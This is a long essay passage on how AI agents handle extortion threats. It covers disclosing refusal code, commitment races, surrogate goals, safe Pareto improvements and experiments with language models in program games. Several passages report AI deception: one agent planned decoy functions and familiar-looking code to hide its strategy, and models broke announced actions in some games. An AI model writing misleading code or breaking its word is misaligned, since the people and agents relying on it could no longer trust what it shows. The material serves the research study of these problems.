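A target that always refuses should usually publish its whole refusal program. Readers, including onlookers who might otherwise make their own threats, can check a few lines of code without trusting new cryptography or a chip manufacturer. Keeping the program secret would not help this target and would make readers wonder whether the program contained an exception.

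Proving one property of the code makes more sense than publishing all of it when the target has to keep something private, such as a list of the people it protects. However, fewer threateners may understand or trust the proof. Suppose the full code would deter 95% of threateners and the proof 85%, and the target loses 10 units each time it refuses a threat. Publishing the code would then reduce its average loss by 1 unit per encounter. The target should publish only if revealing the secrets in the code would do less harm than that to threateners' victims, counting the damage from every later misuse (author's own working).

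Conditional disclosure suits trading partners better than threateners. Trading partners can gain from an agreement, so they may accept limits on how they use the information, whereas a threatener can decline them. Conditional disclosure could still help with a threatener that wants to avoid a damaging refusal and agrees to send a copy of itself into a secure box. The two sides should then fix the question beforehand and allow only one answer, because otherwise the copy could search for a threat that works.

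A target can also combine the three. It could publish the small program that controls its money, prove one property of that program's private settings, and show the rest only to partners whose own code prevents misuse. If its developers are unsure how much to reveal, they should start with the proof, since they can publish the code later but can't withdraw it once it is public.

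## Handling a rival that commits first or will not read

Even full disclosure of the target's code deters only a threatener that reads it before deciding and acts on what it finds. A threatener can decline to read it. It can also publish a few lines of its own code that make a threat and carry it out if the target refuses, whatever the target's program contains. Attested hardware and locked contracts can bind this threatener as firmly as they bind the target, and the proof that it will follow through is as short as the target's proof that it will refuse.

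### The same move for both sides

Suppose the target can choose between a program that refuses everyone and a flexible one that, like a program described earlier, concedes only to an unconditional threatener. The threatener can either threaten unconditionally or read the code and threaten only if the target would concede to it.

| | Flexible target | Target that refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional threatener | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
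| Threatener that reads first | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These are the same payoffs as in the threat game (author's own working). Committing to threaten has replaced threatening, and being flexible has replaced conceding, so readable code has only moved the problem from choosing actions to choosing policies. Each side wants its own policy to ignore the other's and the other's policy to adapt. If both policies ignore each other, the threatener carries out its threat and the payoffs are −1 and −10.

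The target can commit to ignoring the threatener's commitments, the threatener can commit to ignoring that commitment, and so on. A program can avoid this regress by never reading its input, so that it ignores commitments at every level. But both sides can write such a program, so neither can ensure that its commitment is the final one.

As in the threat game, the more yielding policy weakly dominates refusing everyone, so the target has reason to refuse everyone only if its choice affects what kind of threatener it meets. The threatener does better by binding itself than by reading the target's code, unless it is at least 80% sure that the target refuses everyone (author's own working).

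### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. It calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later. Each therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to, even though they would all benefit if everyone learned more first.

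Whether an agent commits first depends on how much it knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on which commitment came earlier. If a threatener binds itself on Monday and a target does so on Tuesday without knowing this, the target has not adapted to the threatener's commitment, and the two are headed for conflict.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are formulas for a fair split, but they sometimes give different answers. Years later the AIs meet, each finds the other's demands unfair, and they go to all-out war. This is a problem for anyone designing a refusal rule, because both AIs had one and neither set out to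 extort anything. If they had only refused, without punishing, they would have lost a deal but not started a war (author's own assessment).

Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, that it can make the commitment credible more easily than a person can, and that its victims may find it harder to retaliate. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This would have gone badly if she could have bound herself to do it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

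Some writers hope that agents could escape the race by being updateless, that is, by following the policy that would have seemed best before they learned anything about their situation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that this would prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked an obvious compromise, but would not end the race. Two updateless agents would each avoid acting on knowledge of the other's demand, since doing so would weaken their position, so they would be playing Chicken without seeing each other. Each would drive on if it expected the other to swerve, and because they might start with different expectations, both could drive on.

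### Refusing unconditional threateners as well

The target can try to remove the profit in becoming an unconditional threatener by refusing such threateners as it refuses all others. Whether this works depends on what other targets do. Suppose a threatener must decide whether to bind itself before it knows which target it will meet. Targets that always concede don't affect this choice. Binding itself gains the threatener 4 from each flexible target, which would refuse it if it were not bound, and loses it 1 on each target that refuses everyone. So it profits from binding itself unless the constant refusers outnumber the flexible targets by at least four to one (author's own working).

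A single target in a large population has almost no effect on that ratio, so it has an incentive to be flexible and let the others deter threats. That incentive disappears if threateners read each target's code before committing, because they can then commit only against the flexible targets. The incentive is also weaker for an AI that runs as many copies, because its developers choose one policy for all of them (author's own assessment).

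Some threateners will commit to their threats whatever policy targets adopt. If they account for 5% of encounters, a target that refuses everyone loses 0.5 on average, while a flexible target that concedes to them loses 0.2. But the flexible policy is worse if it prompts threateners to commit in more than an additional 7.5% of encounters (author's own working).

The essay on rationalist confusions questions whether refusal would have this effect. People who recommend a firm policy often assume that the other side will look at it and choose the best response. But they don't choose their own policy this way, because they don't want to be exploited, and the other side may reason the same way. The essay still predicts that extreme demands will be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. In the threat game, this suggests that refusing unconditional threateners will reduce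 their number without eliminating them.

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, defends refusing an agent that has turned itself into "a rock with an ultimatum", meaning it has made a demand and can no longer respond to anything. Punishing a rock is pointless, but the commenter argues that the refusal is aimed at the agent's earlier decision to become one, which was open to influence. Hiding that decision would not work for long. If most rocks turned out to be former extortionists with well-concealed origins, other players would begin to suspect every rock and refuse them all.

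This seems right, though incomplete. It gives the target another reason to publish its code early, because the most important reader is whoever is deciding what kind of threatener to build (author's own suggestion).

The argument fails for a threatener whose maker never considered how targets would respond, such as one that threatens everybody because of a programming mistake. Refusing it leaves the target 6 worse off and deters nobody. People sensibly jump out of the way of a falling boulder, because jumping doesn't make boulders more likely to fall. A target would like to give in to such threateners for the same reason, but extortionists would then learn to imitate the mistake.

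### Threateners that will not read

A threatener might also choose not to read the target's code, so that nothing in it can influence the decision. Unlike an unconditional threatener, it may still refrain if it expects most targets to refuse to concede, but it threatens if it thinks fewer than 80% would refuse.

Not reading a target's source code hurts a threatener unless targets reward it by conceding to non-readers. If a target refuses readers and non-readers alike, a threatener gets −1 if it doesn't read the code and 0 if it does (author's own working).

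The target can also make its policy widely known. A threatener can more easily leave a file unopened than avoid learning something everyone in its business knows, such as that a particular company's AI has never paid. Such a reputation is weaker evidence than code, because the company might have paid in secret.

### Committing before looking

The 2025 LessWrong post argues that the time pressure in a commitment race is an illusion. On its account, an agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. Neither deadline requires haste. Two very capable agents could think for as long as they liked without simulating each other, and then commit to something moderate.

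The post illustrates this with a pie. Each side commits to the share it will take without seeing the other's choice. If both choose 49%, both get it. If both choose 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The extra penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, a player could demand 70% at no risk, because it would get 70% if the other had asked for only 30%, and 49% otherwise.

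Small overlaps therefore do little damage, but larger ones do much more. If both sides demanded 60% under the same rule, each would get 20%, and if both demanded two thirds or more, nothing would be left (author's own working). The method also requires something the players can divide. In the threat game, a target either concedes or refuses, so any overlap between the two commitments causes the full loss of 10.

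On 13 April the post's author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately enough to be influenced. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent that follows the advice could add an exception and yield to a rock with an ultimatum if the rock became one before realising that the exception would exist. The exception improves the agent's results against such rocks, and it doesn't create more of them because it excludes any that it influenced. But if sensible agents all add the exception, becoming a rock without thinking is a winning strategy after all, and the race may start again. The author still thought that the method could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

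The exception looks like a bad idea for a target that discloses its code. The target would have to establish what the threatener had realised when it bound itself, and the threatener would have a strong incentive to claim ignorance. The exception would also make the target's refusal harder to prove, as with the exception for hopeless cases discussed earlier (author's own assessment).

### A delay before commitments bind

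Two sides that commit without reading each other's commitments could avoid a collision if neither commitment took effect immediately. Both could publish their commitments in a shared registry, where each owner would have a day to withdraw before the commitment became final. The registry would let a commitment depend only on earlier ones. Whoever published second would then know that the other side will not adapt, and would have a strong reason to give way.

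In the threat game, this replaces the payoffs −1, −10 with a win for whoever published first. The two sides still race to publish, but a target can do well in that race. A rule that refuses everyone doesn't depend on who the threatener is, so the target's developers can register it years in advance. A threatener could also register a promise to threaten everyone, but it would lose 1 for every target that had already registered a refusal (author's own working).

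The larger problem is that nobody has to use the registry. A threatener that can bind itself immediately by some other means has no reason to accept a delay, so the registry needs to be the only convincing way to commit, or at least by far the best one. The power to withdraw can also encourage the other side to hold out, because a threatener has a reason to create a conflict if it knows the target will back down on discovering one.

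### What the order of commitment changes

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyzes more precisely what happens when players commit in turn. It defines an absolute commitment as one that is irrevocable and can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Smart contracts are the obvious way to make one.

Landis and Schwartzbach's introductory example is the "letters of last resort", in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Retaliation would save nobody by then, but the possibility of it deters an attack. Landis and Schwartzbach then imagine that spies tell the prime minister that the enemy has ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation, and that it will know what the letter contains. The prime minister can either provoke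 an attack or leave the country defenceless. A prime minister who committed first could have promised not to retaliate if the enemy made the same promise, and to attack otherwise.

A game is called Stackelberg resilient if absolute commitments leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players make them in. The equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that every player would choose its best action at each point that play could reach, so empty threats have no effect. With more than two players, it is NP-hard to tell whether a game is resilient to a commitment by just one of them, which means that no known method is fast for all large games. If the number of players is unlimited, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. For two players who can see each other's moves, however, an efficient method works backwards from the end of the game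 to find every outcome that the first player to commit could bring about.

The threat game is small enough to do by hand (author's own working). The threatener moves first, by threatening or refraining, and the target then responds to any threat. Suppose that the target is the first to commit:

1. After a threat, the choice belongs to the target, so it can bring about either a concession or a refusal.
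2. The threatener chooses whether to threaten. The target can make it refrain by promising to refuse, because the threatener prefers 0 to −1. The target could also bring about a threat and a concession, because the threatener prefers 4 to 0.
3. The target cannot bring about a refused threat, because the threatener would rather refrain.
4. Of the two outcomes available, the target prefers the one that gives it 0.

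A threatener that commits first can choose restraint, but it chooses to force a concession, which works because the target, once threatened, prefers conceding (−4) to refusing (−10). The table gives the result for each arrangement.

| Who commits, in order | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, −4 |
| Threatener only | 4, −4 |
| Target only | 0, 0 |
| Target, then threatener | 0, 0 |
| Threatener, then target | 4, −4 |

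So the threat game is not Stackelberg resilient, which is good for the target, because the target loses 4 without commitments and committing in turn can only improve on that. The threatener's commitment helps it only by coming before the target's. The payoffs −1, −10 don't appear in the table because each player in the model sees the commitments made before its own.

Landis and Schwartzbach also describe a game in which a third player can stop a threat from working. One player uses a commitment to force a second into an outcome that is bad for the second and third. If the third player can commit before the others, it promises to make the threatened outcome milder, and the threat fails. It can't help if it commits last, because it would have to keep a promise that it would by then prefer to break.

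An ally could protect the target in the same way. Suppose the ally commits, before any threat, to repairing 7 of the 10 units of harm whenever the target refuses. The target then loses 3 units by refusing instead of 4 by conceding, so refusal is its best response even to an unconditional threatener. Backups that cut the harm from 10 to 3 would do the same without an ally (author's own working). Either would protect the target from a threatener that never reads its code, which no refusal rule can do.

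Whether committing first pays can also depend on how the transaction is set up. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two smart contracts that hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Under one, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute an item that arrived, and so to lose a deposit. Under the other, disputes can go to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. The seller would risk losing money in the dispute, so the attack no longer pays.

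### When refusal meets a threat

In practice, verifying a commitment takes time, so the two AIs in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example can both lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource before either learns of the other's demand. Each may refuse to make its demand conditional on the other's being compatible, because it reasons that a demand it would withdraw encourages the other AI to demand more.

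Even a short delay in verifying commitments can cause collisions. Suppose a threatener and a target each commit at a random time within the same 100 days, and each needs five days to verify the other's commitment. Nearly 10% of the time, they commit less than five days apart and collide. Otherwise, whoever commits second gives way. The target loses about 2.8 on average, and roughly a third of that comes from collisions (author's own working).

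A target that will never concede can still try to make collisions less harmful. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The Center suggests that single combat between champions may be a historical precedent, since it settled a conflict with much less harm than a battle.

One such change is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. The designers give an AI a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one, hoping that threateners will target the new goal instead. For example, they might make the AI strongly dislike the publication of a meaningless string of digits. If a threat fails, the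 threatener carries it out by publishing the digits, which hurts nobody.

The threatener must expect to do at least as well by threatening the surrogate goal as by threatening the AI's original goal, so the Center requires the AI to be just as likely to concede to either threat when they are equally credible. The threatener should also lose slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat, for example 0.9 for publishing the digits compared with 1 for doing real harm. A threatener facing a target that always refuses then prefers to threaten the surrogate goal, and the people the target protects lose nothing.

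This weakens deterrence slightly. A threatener that loses only 0.9 has to be about 82% sure of refusal, rather than 80%, before it holds back. A target that refused 81% of the time would have deterred threats before, but would now be worth threatening (author's own working). A threatener that reads nothing about the target won't know that the surrogate goal exists.

The Center thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule them out by accident if they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval and a conflict then kills everyone who could approve the change. The Center suggests an explicit exception for that case.

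In simulated conflict, another of the Center's examples, agents bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. This suits rivals dividing territory better than it suits a target with a strict refusal rule. If the simulation showed the target losing, the target would have to hand something over, which would still be a concession (author's own assessment).

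### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build this kind of fallback into programs that read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which bargains as its owner originally intended, and a rule that turns bad outcomes into better ones. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
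2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It applies its own rule to that outcome and checks whether the other program's rule gives the same result. The new outcome must be at least as good for both players.
4. If the two rules agree, it plays its part in the new outcome. If they disagree, it keeps to what its default would have done.

In their example, two AI assistants can schedule a meeting in one of three slots. The first is worth 3 to one assistant's employer and 1 to the other's, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both employers get 0. Each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite because it expects the other to yield. With renegotiation, both can still insist, but if their choices clash, they fall back on the third slot.

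The players might instead disagree about the fallback, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome that both programs included. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least what they would get in their own worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the meeting example, each employer is guaranteed at least 1.

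The theorem assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. Each player must also be certain that nobody will punish them for offering to renegotiate. If no deal results, the other program must respond just as it would have responded to the player's default. And if the player adds a modest fallback to the offer, the other player must not withdraw offers that the first would have preferred.

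### Whether a fallback weakens the refusal

In the threat game, the efficient outcomes are those in which the threatener refrains or the target concedes, along with random mixtures of the two. The threatener's lowest payoff among them is 0, and the target's is −4. The guarantee's fallback would therefore replace −1 for the threatener and −10 for the target with at least 0 and at least −4. The target could never lose more than it would by conceding, but the threatener would no longer lose anything when a threat was refused, so it could threaten everyone and gain from any concession. The guarantee would still hold if every encounter began with a threat and the target lost 4, which is what happens to a target that always concedes (author's own working).

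In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a related flaw in the set-based program, which offers its fallback unconditionally and so invites other agents to bargain harder. The Center expects that making the offer conditional will fix this, but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it does.

For a refusal rule, the fallback has to leave the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. A lottery can do this. After a refusal, both sides would let a public random draw decide whether the threatener carries out its threat. The table shows how the chance of harm affects each side, and how sure of refusal the threatener has to be before it holds back (author's own working).

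| Chance that the threatener does the harm | Payoffs after a refusal | Confidence in refusal needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1, −10 | 80% |
| 50% | −0.5, −5 | 89% |
| 25% | −0.25, −2.5 | 94% |
| 10% | −0.1, −1 | 98% |
| 0% | 0, 0 | No confidence is enough |

A fallback therefore weakens the refusal, but mainly against a threatener that has doubts about it. A threatener that has checked a proof of refusal and knows that the code is in control still loses by threatening when the chance of harm is 10%. The target's average loss also falls, unless the fallback makes threats more than ten times as common.

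A fallback of this kind may not require much trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do, without inspecting how they decide. In its example, two countries that both claim a new shipping route first play a "token game", in which they only write down their moves. They have promised to turn the result into real actions by a fixed rule, which may involve a lottery. Both gain if the rule makes every possible result better for both than it would have been, and if they play the token game as they would have played the real one. A court or a smart contract could enforce such a promise. It could also enforce a promise to abide by a public draw after a refusal (author's own application).

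The threatener still has to want the fallback, and it has good reason to be wary. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a well-meaning AI, Friendly, negotiating with a misaligned one, Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a damaging conflict. It declines a procedure that would make conflict less damaging, because Friendly would then be encouraged to demand more. In the threat game, the lottery with a 10% chance of harm reduces the expected loss for a target that refuses from 10 to 1, which is less than it would lose by conceding. Flexible targets would all start to refuse, and an unconditional threatener would lose the 4 it used to get from each (author's own working).

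The threatener might accept the fallback if it knew that the target would have refused without it. The Center distinguishes two versions of this condition. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. For example, an agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% from everyone but would have demanded 50% had it known that the other side would reject the fallback.

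If a target always refuses, its code establishes participation independence, because its response never changes. The code alone doesn't establish foreknowledge independence, since the developers might have chosen constant refusal only because they expected the fallback to reduce the harm from refusing. A target that published its refusal rule before anyone had proposed a fallback could cite the publication date as evidence of foreknowledge independence (author's own suggestion).

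An unconditional threatener could then use the fallback without losing its hold over flexible targets. Its program would threaten everyone and read a target's code only after the target refused. If the code had refused everyone since before the fallback existed, the program would follow the draw. Otherwise, it would carry out the threat for certain. The threatener would lose no concessions by reading the code at that stage, and it would save 0.9 on average each time it met a long-standing refuser (author's own working). The target should offer the draw only once its evidence of refusal is strong. If the threatener is 90% sure that the target will refuse, the target can halve the chance of harm and still deter the threat, but cutting the chance to a quarter would make the threat worth making.

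## Testing the method with language models

Most of the programs discussed so far exist only on paper. When people entered such programs in tournaments, the programs were poor at reading each other. Glass (2026) describes two Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. In 2013, each program received its opponent's source code, but analysing it worked so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. The 2014 tournament gave every program a safe built-in way to simulate its opponent. Oesterheld recalls a winner that contained cooperative-looking words but defected, which does not match Glass's account of 2013, so the two may have different tournaments in mind.

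Language models can read code they have never seen before, so researchers can use them to test disclosure between agents whose designers have not agreed on anything in advance.

### How well models predict what a program will do

A threatener that reads the target's code has to predict whether the target will refuse. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* measured a similar skill in twelve language models, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

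Since a model might recognise a well-known strategy by its name, the researchers also tested versions without comments or meaningful class names, and versions with almost every name replaced by random text. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
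| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were mostly following what the code does. They made more mistakes on programs that randomise, which is another reason for a target not to concede at random.

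Whether 88% accuracy is enough for deterrence depends partly on what the threatener already believes. Suppose it judges both refusing and conceding programs correctly 88% of the time, and it judges that a target's program refuses. If it previously thought that half of all targets refuse, it is now 88% sure that this one will, and it holds back. If it thought that only one in five refuses, it is about 65% sure and makes the threat (author's own working). However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would very likely do better. The test programs also averaged 76 lines, whereas a refusal rule can be much shorter.

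### Programs that models write for each other

The same paper studied what models do when they write the programs themselves. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, played both sides. In each of ten stages, it wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python program, which then played the game. While writing, the model could see the opponent's program from the previous stage. The finished program received the opponent's current code and could analyse it during play.

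One of the two games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. Each player owns a colour. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and others to mislead their opponents where that would help. They ran each pairing ten times.

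All three types of agent generally scored best against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. A second model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. By its labels, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones that often wrote programs designed to mislead.

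One deceptive agent worked out that its opponent in the Coin Game chose coins by a simple fixed rule. It planned a program that would try each possible move, predict the opponent's reply and pick the move with the best result. To hide this ability, it planned to reuse the opponent's own helper functions so that the program would look "harmless and familiar", add a decoy function that seemed to make the decision, and write comments describing a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The finished program has no decoy function. It also has no comments, perhaps because the coding instructions forbade them. A careful reader can see the prediction step in its main loop.

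A target that intends to concede could use the same tricks, for example by including a prominent refusal function that never affects its answer. The threatener's best defence is to ignore names and comments and work out what the code does. The tests with scrambled names suggest that models can usually do this.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The agents still reacted to each other, but they increasingly relied on what had already happened. Only 9.9% of later programs showed no clear link to the opponent's previous program. This suggests that code matters most to a threatener that has never met the target. After several encounters, the target's record of refusals may matter more than its code (author's own assessment).

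The researchers then used replicator dynamics to see which type of agent would spread from a population with equal numbers of each. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over, and the cooperative and deceptive agents died out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Readable code therefore did not guarantee that cooperative agents would win, even in a game where both players can gain from cooperation.

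In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without any agreement on the text. In ten pairings of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. They avoided the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. But the model's instructions suggested clues such as counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code, and a program written to deceive can easily include the right words.

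### Writing the best reply to visible code

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, OpenAI's o4-mini reads one agent's program and writes the best reply it can for the other agent. It receives any error messages and a record of the payoffs, revises the program several times, and then does the same for the first agent. The finished programs do not read each other.

The researchers tested this method on three small games in which both agents always receive the same payoff. In two of them, the agents reached the best possible totals, 6 and 22, straight away. In the third, which penalises some failures to coordinate, they needed one revision. A harder task, in which two agents must collect food together on a grid, gave unstable results. Some programs crashed, average performance fell in the later revisions, and the method returned the programs from the 16th revision because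 they had scored highest.

The paper notes that agents with shared interests have no incentive to deceive each other. A threatener and its target don't share interests, and this method would probably serve the target badly (author's own working). If the threatener refrains, the target earns 0 whether it refuses or concedes, so a model revising a target that refuses may switch it to conceding. The threatener's best reply is then to threaten, and the target's best reply is to keep conceding, so neither program changes again. The method finally returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff, but this doesn't help, because "refrain, refuse" and "threaten, concede" both add up to 0. Developers who use a model to improve a target's code should therefore not let it revise the refusal rule.

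### Rules in plain English

Glass replaces programs with short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either share them equally with a recipient or keep them all. Each player's document explains how that player would decide as dictator, and the decision can depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and applies the dictator's rule.

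The payoff from receiving an amount v is ln(1 + v), so an extra unit is worth less to a player that already has many. Sharing gives each player a payoff of about 3.43. Taking gives the dictator about 4.11 and the recipient nothing. By sharing, the dictator gives up about 0.68, which is about a fifth of what the recipient gains.

Glass entered nine documents and had each play the dictator against all nine, including itself. A rule called Mirror, which shares with a recipient if and only if that recipient would share with it, had the highest total, 59.06. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43, the two lowest totals. These low scores don't count against a target that always refuses threats, because refusing removes the reason to threaten it, whereas always sharing gives others a reason to exploit the player (author's own assessment).

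Different models usually interpreted the same rules the same way, which is the more useful finding for disclosure. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. All the disagreements concerned borderline judgements, such as whether a player's rule is too generous to players that always take. A rule to refuse every demand on a fixed list would require fewer such judgements.

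When Mirror is paired with its own copy, the documents alone do not settle the outcome, because both could consistently share or both could consistently take. Glass found that the model resolved such circular cases in favour of sharing, on the grounds that reciprocal strategies usually cooperate. A similar circle would arise if a target refused only threateners that would refrain from threatening it. The outcome could then depend on which model the threatener used to interpret the target's rule (author's own working).

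In eight of Claude Fable 5's decisions, a cybersecurity filter blocked a harmless document, so another Claude model had to decide instead. A refusal rule that lists types of cyberattack might trigger the same kind of filter, which would prevent the threatener from reading it.

The experiment tests how models interpret rules, but not whether they would be deterred. The model had to follow the dictator's document and had nothing to gain by departing from it.

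### How models respond to threats and promises

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 101 scenarios involving a threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In a second version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

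The aim was to give a model a surrogate goal, so that it would respond to the threat to burn money exactly as it would to the harmful threat. Training the model further on examples worked much better than simply instructing it. So did having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation.

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones until the instructions addressed this. Some of the work used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may behave differently. Still, if new instructions can change whether a model refuses, a threatener has good reason to want a fixed program to make the decision. The study could not measure deterrence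 because the threats were scripted and the threatener never saw the model's policy.

Current models also vary in whether they keep their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements in one game and 97% in another. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 62% across games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10% to 99%. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, their private plans had usually already described the deviation.

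The models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. In one game, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when others announced that they would, while Claude and GPT announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round on average, compared with 2.62 for each of the others. When Claude and GPT played each other, at first they misled each other about 90% of the time, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive meals.

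A target that only announces that it will refuse therefore can't assume every threatener will interpret the announcement the same way. Some models might believe it at once, and others only after seeing the target keep its word.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make or recommend irreversible commitments without first considering better options, such as safe Pareto improvements. Such hasty commitments could turn a model into an unconditional threatener. The Center intends to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. It links to a preliminary example but does not seem to have published results from these tests yet. It reports informally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation.

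### A test of disclosed refusal

No published study seems to have shown a language model a target's refusal code and then let the model choose whether to threaten the target. Such a test could be inexpensive, since all the experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* together cost less than $50. The design and calculations below are the author's own.

One model would play the threatener in the threat game, with instructions to maximise its payoff. Another would write the target's program to a given specification, and the researchers would check that the program behaved as specified. The program alone would answer threats, and the threatener would know this. The threatener would also know that only one target in five refuses. Each program would face threateners under four conditions:

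1. **Hidden.** The threatener learns nothing about this particular target.
2. **Announced.** The threatener reads a statement that the target will refuse.
3. **Shown.** The threatener reads the target's full code.
4. **Shown with a proof.** The threatener also receives a proof of refusal, if a valid one exists, and a tool to check it.

The target programs should include one that always refuses, one that always concedes, and one that concedes but contains a decoy refusal function. A fourth would have the exception discussed earlier for harms above 50 units. In games against this fourth program, the threatener would choose the size of the threat, and the payoffs would be the same as before.

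The researchers would record how often the threatener makes a threat. In a separate copy of the conversation, they would ask the threatener to estimate the probability that the target will refuse, and compare the estimate with the 80% threshold. Using a separate copy prevents the question from influencing the threatener's decision.

**Checks before the main test.** Safety training may make a model reluctant to threaten anyone. If it rarely threatens a target that it knows will concede, its restraint towards targets that refuse is not evidence about the effect of disclosure. Describing the same game in neutral terms, with actions called "left" and "right", would help distinguish this reluctance from a response to the disclosed code.

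The researchers should also measure each model's threshold, meaning how likely refusal must be before the model stops making threats. They could show it a program that always refuses and explain that a human will override the program and concede in 5%, 15%, 25% or 50% of games. A model that maximises its payoff should threaten at 25% and 50% but not at 5% or 15%. If a model still threatens at 15%, its threshold is above 85%.

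If the source code is hidden, a threatener that reasons well would threaten every target, because four out of five concede. A target's announcement that it will refuse should not change this if the targets that concede announce the same thing. If the code is visible, the threatener should threaten every target except the program that always refuses.

| Result for the program that always refuses | Meaning |
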